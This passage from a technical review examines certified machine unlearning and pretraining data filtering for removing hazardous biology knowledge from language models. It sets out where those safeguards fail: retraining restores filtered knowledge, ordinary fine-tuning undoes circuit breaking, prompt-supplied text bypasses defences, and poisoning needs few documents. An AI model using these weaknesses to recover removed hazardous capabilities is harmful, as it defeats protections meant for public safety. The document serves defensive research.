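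In general this is computationally hard, so Wei and colleagues assume that every topic has an anchor word, which appears in that topic with at least some minimum probability and never in any other. The learner counts how often each pair of words occurs in the same document, uses the counts to find the anchor words, and then expresses every other word as a mixture of them. For example, if "goalkeeper" is the anchor word for football and "senator" is the anchor word for politics, a word that often occurs with each of them belongs partly to both topics.

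To delete documents, the algorithm subtracts their word pairs from the stored counts and keeps the same anchor words. It then corrects each word's mixture with one Newton step and adds noise to the table. Its running time does not depend on the size of the original corpus. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the stored counts take up about ten gigabytes at four bytes each.

Wei and colleagues adapt the definition of deletion capacity from Sekhari and colleagues, with the largest error in any entry of the table in place of the test loss. The requirement is milder in one way, since the guarantee has to hold for 90 per cent of the datasets that the source could produce and not for all of them. They prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the algorithm can delete at least

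m / (r²√(nr))

documents. The r² reflects how much a deletion can disturb the estimate of a single topic, since each topic has only a share of the corpus to support it. The √(nr) comes from the noise, which has to hide a change spread over all nr entries of the table. That number is also the model's parameter count, so the capacity still falls with the square root of the number of parameters, as it does for private training.

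With a billion documents, 50,000 words and ten topics, and with the constants set to 1, the formula gives a limit of about 14,000 documents. With a hundred topics, the limit is 45. The constants could lower these figures a great deal. The proof also limits the size of the request so that the anchor words stay the same. This second limit depends on how much the pattern of words appearing with each anchor word differs from any mixture of the other anchor words' patterns. If that difference is 0.1, the ten topics are equally common and the original table is accurate to 0.01, the second limit for a billion documents is a tenth of a document. The true limit is probably much higher, but the proof does not establish that.

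The capacity is larger after someone adapts the model to a narrow task, such as telling political news from sport. The adapted model is a small classifier on top of the topic table, and it can lose about mq/(r√(nr)) documents, where q is the share of the corpus taken up by the rarest topic the task depends on. With a hundred topics and a task whose rarest topic fills 5 per cent of the corpus, the capacity rises from 45 to about 220 documents. The algorithm achieves this by changing the classifier and leaving the topic table as it was.

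That works only if the developer keeps the table private. Wei and colleagues show that if the developer releases the table along with the classifier, deletion is as hard as it was before adaptation. They consider such a release unrealistic, because the classifier is of little use without the table, and anyone who wants the table can get it from the original pretrained model. But companies that publish a language model's weights release the equivalent of both, and users often adapt the base model to new tasks. A developer worried about hazardous knowledge would get no benefit from the larger capacity.

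In all of these results, the forget set is a list of documents, and the algorithm cannot remove a topic. It reuses the old anchor words, so the model has the same r topics after any permitted request. If ten topics share a billion documents equally, each makes up about 100 million documents' worth of text, far above the 14,000 the formula allows. The accuracy condition also works against removing a topic, because it compares the table with the true one, including the column for the topic a developer might want to remove.

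Removing a topic from this model would be easy because each topic has its own column, which a developer could delete without touching the others. A transformer has no separate column for a topic such as virology. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that topic models miss important features of modern language models, such as predicting each word from the ones before it. Their proof also depends on breaking a hard, non-convex learning problem into easily solved steps, the last of which is convex.

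## Do the guarantees survive without convexity?

Without convexity, theorists can still prove that an unlearned model is close to the reference model. But these proofs usually require far more noise than in the convex case, and they guarantee little about accuracy.

### Where the proofs use convexity

The convex proofs rely on Sekhari and colleagues' bound on how far a deletion moves the minimum of the training loss. At the old minimum, the average loss on the remaining examples has a small slope, because the deleted examples no longer balance them. Under strong convexity, the slope grows by at least λ for every unit of distance from the new minimum, so the two minima must be close.

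The argument depends on the loss having a single lowest point, so that retraining leads to the same model whatever the random seed. It also depends on the loss having a minimum curvature, so that a small remaining gradient means the model is close to that point.

*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) tightens the distance bound for convex losses with a regulariser, such as regularised logistic regression. It replaces the worst-case slope L with a measure of how badly the retrained model predicts the deleted examples. If the remaining data contain the same pattern as the deleted examples, the original and retrained models are close. The bound would be looser for a subject that nothing else in the corpus covers.

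Even convex models stop meeting these assumptions when they have about as many parameters as examples. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) shows this for ridge regression. If each example's curvature stays below a fixed limit, its only guaranteed upward curvature is its share of the penalty, which is proportional to 1/n. For a billion documents that is around a billionth, whereas the earlier billion-document comparison assumed 1. The paper also proves that one noisy Newton step still works in this setting if the number of examples to delete grows more slowly than n^(1/4), which is about 180 for a billion examples.

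### A loss with two valleys

Suppose a model has one parameter w and the training loss (w² − 1)² + 1.53w. This loss has two valleys, with their lowest points near 0.61 and −1.15, and gradient descent that starts at w = 1 settles at 0.61. If a deletion changes 1.53 to 1.55, the right-hand valley disappears, and gradient descent from the same start settles at −1.16. The slope changes by 0.02 and the model moves by about 1.8. If the loss were strongly convex with λ = 1, the same change in slope could move the model by at most 0.02.

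The random seed causes the same problem even when no data is deleted, because a run that starts at −1 ends in the other valley. The Newton step also fails. It divides the slope by the curvature, so it jumps very far where the curvature is near zero and moves uphill where the curvature is negative.

### Damping the Newton step

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, add a constant μ to the curvature in every direction, large enough to outweigh any downward curve. They also keep the overall length of the parameter vector below a limit C during training, so any two models are at most 2C apart. They assume that the slope and the curvature change at limited rates, with M as the limit for the curvature. The damped step then lands within

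2C(MC + μ)/(μ + λ_min)

of the retrained model, where λ_min is the lowest curvature in any direction.

If the loss curves downwards in any direction at the trained model, λ_min is negative and this bound is larger than 2C. But the original model is within 2C of the retrained one, so the certificate requires more noise than a method that skips the Newton step. In a test on an image classifier, the bound fell from about 35,000 without damping to 43.8 with μ = 10,000, while the true distance stayed at about 26. Heavier damping improves the bound mainly by shrinking the update towards zero.

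Hiding a distance of 43.8 with ε = 1 and δ = 10^−5 requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 210 to every parameter, which would destroy the network. *Rewind-to-Delete*, by Mu and Klabjan, reports that researchers often use a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 instead. With a distance bound of 43.8, that corresponds to an ε of nearly ten million. Zhang and colleagues also choose the smoothness constants by hand, because computing them for a real network is intractable, and acknowledge that this makes the certified level imprecise.

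The same classifier recognised 88.0 per cent of the deleted images before unlearning and 87.8 per cent afterwards, compared with 82.7 per cent after retraining. The update had some effect, since the unlearned classifier needed 25 passes over those images to learn them again, compared with 17 for the retrained model.

Bui and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, refine the damped step by choosing the damping automatically. They also cut the memory needed to roughly the size of the model, so they avoid storing the convex method's 400-exabyte Hessian. They warn that Newton's method may not converge if the retrained model is far from the original. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, find that the damped step loses more accuracy relative to retraining when the deleted data look less like a random sample.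 This matters for concept removal because the data on a single subject are very far from a random sample. They propose taking several short Newton steps instead, each confined to a region where the approximation is reliable.

### Rewinding to a checkpoint

Mu and Klabjan's method avoids the Hessian. It trains the model with T steps of gradient descent and saves a copy K steps before the end. After a deletion request, it loads this checkpoint, runs K steps on the retain set and adds Gaussian noise. They compare the result with a run that starts from the same weights but never uses the forget set, so differences in random initialization don't affect the comparison.

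The proof tracks how far apart the two runs can drift. While the original run still uses the forget set, each step adds a small gap, and the curvature can magnify the existing gap. If β is the largest curvature, η the step size and the request a small share of the data, the noise must be proportional to

(1 + ηβ)^T − (1 + ηβ)^K.

The noise falls to zero at K = T, where the method is full retraining, but most of the drop comes when K is close to T. With ηβ = 0.1 and T = 100, repeating 50 of the training steps lowers the noise by less than 1 per cent, and repeating 90 lowers it by 39 per cent. If the request covers one example in a thousand, ε = 1, δ = 10^−5 and the other constants are 1, the noise after those 90 steps still has a standard deviation of about 80 in every parameter.

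The method therefore suits short, gentle training. Its theorem also covers only full-batch gradient descent, which uses every example at every step, while developers train language models on small batches. When other researchers later ran the method with full batches and noise set by the theorem, they kept T at 40 because the noise grows exponentially with T. Their image classifier reached about 4 per cent accuracy, against about 55 per cent with ordinary training. Mu and Klabjan's experiments used large batches and a fixed noise level, so their accuracy figures don't measure how much accuracy is lost in certifying a small ε.

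### Fine-tuning with clipping and noise

*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that requires no assumptions about the loss or how the developer trained the model. The method first shrinks the parameter vector to a maximum length C₀ (clipping), then fine-tunes on the retain set, clipping the gradient at every step to a maximum length C₁ and adding noise to every parameter.

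We can see why this works by comparing the run with a second one that starts from a model trained without the forget set and follows the same procedure. Clipping puts the two starting points at most 2C₀ apart, and each step of size γ can widen the gap by at most 2γC₁. The noise at every step hides part of the gap, so after enough steps the two runs are nearly indistinguishable. The guarantee is the same whether the forget set contains one document or ten million, because it assumes nothing about the original model.

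However, the procedure erases much of the model. In one experiment on a 20,000-parameter image classifier, accuracy fell to almost zero during 30 noisy steps, then overtook retraining after about one further pass over the data. Koloskova and colleagues conclude that some useful information survived, but their settings make that doubtful. A penalty on large parameters halves every parameter at each step, so 30 steps shrink the original weights to about a billionth of their size while adding fresh noise. The model may have overtaken retraining mostly because it had a good starting point for new training.

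*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) describes the drop in accuracy as severe and says that later fine-tuning cannot fully repair it. The paper proposes adding the noise to one subspace of the parameters at a time.

The table compares the largest tests. ResNet-18 is an image-recognition network with about 11 million parameters. AUC measures how well a classifier ranks examples, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect ranking.

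| Method | Main assumptions | Largest network | Effect on test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped Newton step (Zhang and colleagues) | Smooth slope and curvature, limited parameter length | ResNet-18 | Accuracy 93.3% before, 92.9% after; 93.3% if retrained |
| Rewinding (*Rewind-to-Delete*) | Smooth loss, limited slopes, full-batch training | ResNet-18 | AUC 0.984 before, 0.948 to 0.953 after; 0.984 if retrained |
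| Noisy fine-tuning (Koloskova and colleagues) | None about the loss | 20,000 parameters, or three new layers on a frozen ResNet-18 | Falls to almost zero, then reaches 50% accuracy in 23 passes over the data; 30 if retrained |

### What an auditor can detect

A certificate gives an upper limit on ε. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) estimates a lower limit by experiment. Two of the three researchers also helped develop noisy fine-tuning, one of the methods they test.

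The audit of certified methods divides 4,500 training images into six batches. Each run includes three randomly chosen batches in training and then deletes them. The auditor sees the unlearned model's predictions and guesses which three batches were deleted. There are 20 possible answers, and guessing right more often than chance allows proves a lower bound on ε.

In tests of a version of noisy fine-tuning that clips the whole model at every step, the detected ε was about zero whether the guaranteed ε was 1, 10 or 100,000.

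One explanation is that the proofs are loose. At the promised ε of 100,000, the method clipped the model's parameter vector to a length of 0.225 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to each parameter. The proof has to cover two clipped models that point in opposite directions. These would be 0.45 apart, or 450 standard deviations, which corresponds to an ε of about 450²/2, or 100,000. Two real models that differ by a few thousand images are probably much closer. The noise from a single step, summed over the network's roughly 270,000 parameters, is also more than twice as long as the clipped model, so little of the original model may be left to detect.

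The other explanation is that the auditor is weak. With only 20 possible answers, even ten runs of perfect guessing would prove an ε of no more than about 4, and the experiment's 100 runs raise that limit only slightly, so the audit could never have detected an ε of 100,000. The limit does not explain a result of zero, but another test suggests that the auditor underestimates ε. Sarmasarkar and colleagues deliberately used far too little noise for any certificate, and a second version of their auditor still detected an ε of only 0.112 after the first step.

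The gap between the promised and detected ε was much smaller for convex losses. For a method that clips a linear-regression model and adds noise, the auditor detected an ε of about 2.5, against a promised 10. For the Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues on a one-parameter cubic loss, it detected about 2.3, against a promised 100. But convexity was not the only difference, because the auditor could also inspect the weights directly and had 200,000 test samples. Proofs can be loose for convex problems too. On a logistic loss, the auditor detected nothing, and the actual distance between the unlearned and retrained models was about 0.003 per cent of the distance the proof allows.

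Uncertified methods did worse. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone gave a detected ε of 81.5 on randomly chosen images. Zhang and colleagues' method, with noise of 0.001, gave 142.5. Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute this result to a certificate that requires convexity, but Zhang and colleagues' theorem does not require it. A more likely cause is that the audit used too little damping and noise to meet the theorem's conditions. Raising the noise to 0.01 lowered the detected ε to 0.2, but it also lowered test accuracy from 51 to 19 per cent.

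### Convex reasoning inside one basin

Results proved for convex losses might still hold in the region where training takes place. Mu and Klabjan make a version of this argument using the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It requires half the squared slope to be at least a fixed multiple of the loss's height above its minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck higher up. The loss (ab − 1)² meets the condition away from a = b = 0, but it is not convex, because it is 0 at both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) and 0.32 halfway between them.

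If the loss on the retain set meets the condition, Mu and Klabjan bound the test loss of the rewound model. They cite earlier research showing that networks with far more parameters than data points meet the condition near their starting weights. The bound includes a noise term that grows with √d, as in the convex theory.

This brings back the accuracy guarantee, but it does not make the reference model easier to reach. The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both perfect solutions in the same basin, yet they are 2.1 apart. The noise still has to cover distances like this, and its formula still includes the exponential growth. Mu and Klabjan's experiments use a small network for hospital data and a ResNet-18. Researchers still need to check whether a trained transformer meets the condition, and whether it would stay in the same basin if a developer removed a whole subject from its corpus.

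### From image classifiers to language models

A search of preprints posted since December 2025 found no certified method applied to a large language model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited only one text model, a character-level model with 825,220 parameters trained on Shakespeare's plays, and they tested only uncertified methods on it. *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers, names noisy fine-tuning as the way to certify deletion in deep networks.

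Model size is the main obstacle to that route. For the same noise in each parameter, going from 20,000 parameters to ten billion makes the total disturbance about 700 times as large, and Koloskova and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be hard to scale for this reason. Their experiment with a frozen ResNet-18 reduces the problem by unlearning only three new layers. Its certificate covers the whole network because the frozen part was never trained on the forget set. A language model that learned about pathogens during pretraining has no such part, so the method would have to add noise to all of its parameters.

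## Knowledge repeated across many training documents

A certified method for transformers, if someone found one, would only bring a model close to the reference model, which might still have the dangerous knowledge. Researchers can test whether it does by building the reference model. They flag every document they can find on a subject and train a model from scratch without them, a process called pretraining filtering. If the filter catches the full concept set, the result is the model that Triantafillou and colleagues propose as the target for concept removal.

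### A model that never read the flagged papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The models differed in which documents a filter had removed from their training data. The filtering targeted the biology that the WMDP benchmark tests, which is related to biological weapons but mostly harmless in itself.

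The filter had two stages. For the first, a language model read 15,231 papers from the collection published with WMDP and listed technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. A program then searched the training documents for those terms, and about 92 per cent contained fewer than two. A small classifier judged the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including papers they rewrote as lectures, exams and articles so that it would recognise the same facts in other forms. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training.

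The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. That removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final phase with more specialist text.

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge in two ways. The first used 868 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, leaving out those that three other language models had guessed correctly from the options alone. In the second, the model scored each possible answer separately, without seeing the options together, and the highest-scoring answer counted as its choice. Random guessing gives 25 per cent on both. The table also shows MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and the average of four general tests that include it.

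| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

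The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing when the options were shown. Some of that margin may come from test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full WMDP biology test. Filtering barely changed the models' general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing biology by training them on 24,453 hazardous-biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards is circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that hazardous text produces scrambled internal signals. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did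 not raise the filtered models' scores. Unrelated text can't supply facts about pathogens, so those facts must still have been in the circuit-broken model's weights.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well if the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

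Filtering has worked less well against toxic language than against scientific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because of how many documents teach each one. A model can learn a precise scientific fact only from the small share of documents that contain it, whereas a tendency to be rude does not depend on any exact piece of information. If they are right, facts are easier to remove because there is at least a concept set to find.

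### How many documents teach the subject?

The measured size of the full concept set depends on the filter's threshold. When O'Brien and colleagues kept both stages but made the classifier much less strict, the filter removed only 0.94 per cent of the documents in the main phase, about a ninth of what the strictest version removed. In a corpus of a billion documents, the set would contain 9.4 million documents at one threshold and 84 million at the other. A developer who later changes the threshold has to train the model again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities.

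The filters also make mistakes. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the filter used in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, but that only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous. If ten million documents taught the subject, the filter would miss 200,000 of them.

A classifier's test score may not predict how well it filters. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study at Anthropic, compared six ways of spotting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model. A large model following written instructions did best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. But when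 the researchers used the large model to check the small one's choices, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents.

Their best filter, the small model alone, lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over guessing. It had no significant effect on general tests, code or prose. Chen and colleagues do not give the size of the model they tested, and the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that they had little room to measure a drop.

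Filters select documents by topic, but the full concept set consists of the documents that teach the concept. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that the two can differ because some text improves a capability without containing the relevant knowledge, so a classifier would miss it. A document on another topic can also contain one useful sentence. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase.

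Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because models this small know too little for tests of dangerous knowledge to be informative. A classifier marked medical words and phrases, and they hid these from the model during training. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the result matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Token filtering brought accuracy on two medical exams close to guessing, with no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

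The filtered models could still recognise medicine. A simple classifier using their internal signals separated medical from non-medical words almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's signals, and the gap was smaller for larger models. This would be useful to a developer who wants a model to refuse medical questions.

Shilov and colleagues found further evidence that documents about one subject can teach a model about another. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia without the articles that Wikipedia's own classifier had labelled as biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They then trained a second model without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. The second model was worse at predicting biology text, so those additional articles had taught the first model some biology.

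### What the missed documents do

A filter that misses a few documents loses much of its effect. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove the Spanish from a set of children's stories in English and Spanish. They knew each story's language, so they could choose how many Spanish stories the filter missed. The model's knowledge of Spanish rose quickly once even a small share got through. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the labels from their classifier for medical text and also found that the first few errors did the most damage. They could compensate with a more aggressive filter, which removed nearly all the medical text and only part of the rest. Larger models learned the remaining subjects well enough from what was left, although performance on everything fell somewhat.

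Shilov and colleagues also tested a method that tolerates missed documents by reserving a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Flagged documents update only that part, which the developer deletes after training. Unflagged documents on the same subject tend to update it too, because the network already uses it for that subject. When a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, went unflagged, the model left after deletion retained as much knowledge of Spanish as an ordinary model would gain from about one million tokens. If this worked for hazardous knowledge, a developer would not need to find the full concept set. But the model had only 64 million parameters, and a second language is much easier to separate from the rest of a corpus than one branch of biology is.

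Researchers disagree about how well filtering works as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective with size, at least up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse once models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful documents in a corpus. That research found that the number of documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A larger corpus would then need a more accurate filter. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but not to keep working as models improve. The largest model here with a published size has 6.9 billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how well filtering would work on the strongest current models.

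Estimates of how much retraining a filtered model withstands also vary widely. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia, retraining the filtered model to match an unfiltered one took about 85 million tokens of biology text, more than half of the roughly 137 million the filter had removed.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) reported a very different figure. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of an educational web corpus and trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on the rest. After further training on about 100,000 tokens of medical research papers, the largest model matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers. Part of the difference probably comes from the test, because the unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, and a filtered model could catch up on research papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary. Glarou and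 Jaggi also chose the training settings that worked fastest for the attacker. Their result is still a reason not to treat a high loss after filtering as proof that a model will be slow to learn the removed subject.

### Similar examples left behind

A retrained model can also do well on deleted material because similar examples remain in the training data. In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) measured this retained support for models that predict the properties of crystals. They did not study language models. They define the deletion floor as a retrained model's average loss on the deleted example. If the floor is low, the example is still easy to predict after a perfect deletion.

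Suppose that one retained example closely resembles the deleted one. The retrained model's error on the deleted example is then at most the sum of

- its error on the retained example,
- the change in its prediction between the two examples, and
- the difference between their true values.

If these are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03, the retrained model's prediction is within 0.10 of the deleted value, although it never saw that value.

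Polat and colleagues tested this on artificial data made of 90 families of near-identical points and 160 isolated points. They deleted one member of a family, refitted the model and measured its squared error on the deleted point as a fraction of its usual test error. The median fraction was 0.326 when the deleted point was the only member of its family, 0.041 when one relative remained and 0.020 when 15 remained. Most of the drop therefore came from the first relative. Larger families also meant larger datasets, which may account for some of the later drop.

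They also deleted crystals one at a time from a database of 44,344 and compared two models, one more flexible than the other. In 104 of 200 deletions, the more flexible model's prediction for the deleted crystal changed more than the other model's, yet it was still more accurate after retraining. A large change in a model after deletion is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost the knowledge.

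Paraphrases in a language model's corpus probably correspond to family members. If the drop from one relative to none is as steep for text as it is for these points, a developer gains little from finding most of the documents on a fact and must find nearly all. That matches the filtering experiments, where the first few missed documents did the most damage. But the bound is hard to apply to language models, because there is no simple measure of distance between two texts, and two documents can share a fact without sharing any wording.

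### Facts that follow from other facts

A developer might delete every document that states a fact and still fail to remove the fact, because it may follow from others. Suppose one document says Marta was born in the year the Berlin Wall fell, and many others say the Wall fell in 1989. Deleting every document that states Marta's year of birth as 1989 leaves both premises in the corpus. A model that learns both and can combine them can still give the year.

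If A and B together imply C, a model can still infer C after C alone is deleted. The developer has to delete A or B as well, and both may be worth keeping. If C follows from ten pairs of facts, the developer must delete at least one fact from each pair, and many documents may teach each fact. The other options are worse. Making the model unable to combine facts would ruin it for most purposes. Training it to avoid C only suppresses C, because the premises remain and a user could still lead the model through the steps.

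Models do make such inferences. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, although no document in the fine-tuning data named the city. This ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns, but models have become much better at reasoning since.

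Tests with indirect questions support the same conclusion. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, one of the facts to remove was that the father of an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, is a civil engineer. After unlearning, a model no longer gave this answer when the question named the author, but it did when asked about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. Across many such indirect questions, RMU reduced leaks by only 6.7 per cent, and a method that detects and disrupts sensitive questions reduced them by 11.2 per cent. This is weaker evidence of inference than the Paris experiment, because both methods probably left the facts in the model.

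By this argument, the full concept set for hazardous knowledge must also include documents that supply a premise for a dangerous conclusion without mentioning the conclusion. A filter that looks for dangerous content would probably miss them. The size of the set depends on the model trained on the data. It could be larger for a stronger model, which could work out the conclusion from textbooks, while a weaker model might need a document that states it.

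### Limits that retraining itself meets

The data left after deletion can preserve knowledge through missed documents, similar examples and inference. Retraining from scratch uses the same data, so it has the same limits. A better unlearning algorithm cannot remove these limits, because the (ε, δ) guarantee requires its output to be close to what retraining would produce.

Polat and colleagues calculate how little room the guarantee leaves. Suppose that a loss lies between 0 and 1, that the retrained model's average loss on the deleted material is Φ, and that δ is zero. The average loss of the unlearned model can then be no higher than the smaller of

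e^ε · Φ and 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − Φ).

Similar formulas limit how low it can go. The proof uses only the definition of the guarantee, so it applies to language models as well as crystals.

The same bounds apply to test accuracy. The strictly filtered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 35.4 per cent on hazardous questions with the options shown. If that is typical of such models, an unlearned model that matches them with ε = 0.1 must score between 32 and 39 per cent on average. Lowering the score to 25 per cent would need an ε of at least 0.35, which is still a fairly strict guarantee. But suppose enough supporting documents remain for the retrained model to answer a question correctly 99 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 25 per cent needs an ε of at least 4.3, because wrong answers must become 75 times as common. A guarantee that weak allows the two models to behave very differently.

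Deletion capacity mostly limits methods that use less compute than retraining. A small forget set may be within a certified method's capacity, but it leaves most of the supporting documents in place. To remove that support, the developer has to submit nearly every document that teaches the subject. If the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed the same shares from a corpus of a billion documents, they would remove between 9.4 and 84 million. In the earlier billion-document comparison, only resumed training could delete that many.

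A developer can try to make a model know less than the reference model does. Glarou and Jaggi did this by adding one step of gradient ascent on the removed medical documents after every 50 steps of ordinary training. Their 1.03-billion-parameter model was much worse at medical questions than one trained with filtering alone. It needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with the unfiltered model, 20 times as many as the filtered model needed. Its loss on general text was only about 0.03 higher than the filtered model's. A developer worried about pathogens may want this result, but the model would not meet the (ε, δ) guarantee. If a test of medical knowledge gave a failing score to 99 per cent of such models and to 1 per cent of models trained with filtering alone, the guarantee could not hold for any ε below about 4.6.

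## Hazardous and benign knowledge that share structure

Glarou and Jaggi removed medical knowledge with little harm to the model's predictions on general text, but other removals do much more damage to abilities the developer wants to keep. One explanation, based on the deletion-capacity theorems, is that accuracy falls because the request covers many examples and certified methods add noise to every parameter of a large model. The other is entanglement, in which the knowledge to remove and the knowledge to keep share structure inside the model, so changing one also changes the other.

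The capacity formulas give the same limit for any two requests of the same size to the same model, regardless of subject. If entanglement causes the damage, removing a subject with many close neighbours should harm the model more than removing an isolated subject of the same size.

Hazardous knowledge often overlaps with useful knowledge. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, points out that designing vaccines and antibodies draws on the same biology as making a virus spread more easily. There are several reasons a transformer would store both together. Both kinds of text use the same technical vocabulary. Both tasks rely on general representations built in the early and middle layers, and they diverge mainly in later layers. A network also stores more features than it has dimensions, so even unrelated facts can share neurons.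 The dual-use objection to removing knowledge is that if the same biology serves medicine and harm, a developer can't remove the harmful knowledge without losing some of the medical knowledge.

### A limit set by overlap

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this objection for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. Its running example is a model that should stop drawing horses but keep drawing donkeys.

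They record the model's activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces, for many prompts. The activations of all the prompts that make the model draw a horse form a region, and each other concept has its own region. Widening every region by a small radius gives it a volume. The theorem is then

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L,

where

- κ is the share of the target concept's region that other concepts' regions also cover,
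- ε is the erasure error, the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target (it is unrelated to the ε of (ε, δ)-unlearning),
- γ is the preservation error, a ceiling on how far the edit moves the activations of prompts about other concepts, on average, and
- L is the most that the probability of drawing a concept can change for each unit of distance that the activations move.

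Suppose a prompt makes the original model draw a horse every time, and the edit must reduce that probability to at most ε. If L is the most the probability can change per unit of movement in the activations, the activations must move by at least (1 − ε)/L. The edit also moves the activations of some prompts about donkeys, because they lie inside the horse region. If a share κ of the prompts about other concepts have activations there, the average shift across all prompts about other concepts is at least κ(1 − ε)/L. Perfect erasure (ε = 0) and perfect preservation (γ = 0) therefore cannot both hold when κ is above zero.

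Wang and colleagues estimated κ for horses by taking 50 activations from horse prompts and counting how many lay as close to an activation of a related concept as two horse activations typically lie to each other. This gave a κ of 0.81. They estimated L at 0.174. If the edited model may still draw a horse 5 per cent of the time, its activations for horse prompts must move by at least 0.95/0.174, or about 5.5, so γ must be at least 0.81 × 5.5, or about 4.4. For castles, κ is 0.27 and the lower limit on γ is about 1.5. The formula does not include the number of training images, deletions or parameters.

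The theorem does not prove that the model gets worse at drawing donkeys. Swapping two neurons changes a network's activations but not its images, so a change in activations doesn't by itself show a loss of ability. L is only an upper limit on how much the output changes when the activations change, so the output may not change at all.

To get from κ to the average shift, Wang and colleagues also assume, in their full proof, that at least a share κ of the prompts about other concepts fall in the overlap. But κ is a share of the horse region, not of those prompts. Their main tests use 65 concepts, seven of which count as neighbours of the horse. Even if every prompt about those seven landed in the horse region, they would cover only 7 of the 64 other concepts, or 11 per cent, and the lower limit would drop from 4.4 to about 0.6. The proof also assumes that an edit moves prompts with similar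 activations by similar amounts. That might not hold for an edit that acts earlier, where the model can still tell the word "donkey" from the word "horse".

### Thirteen methods on an image generator

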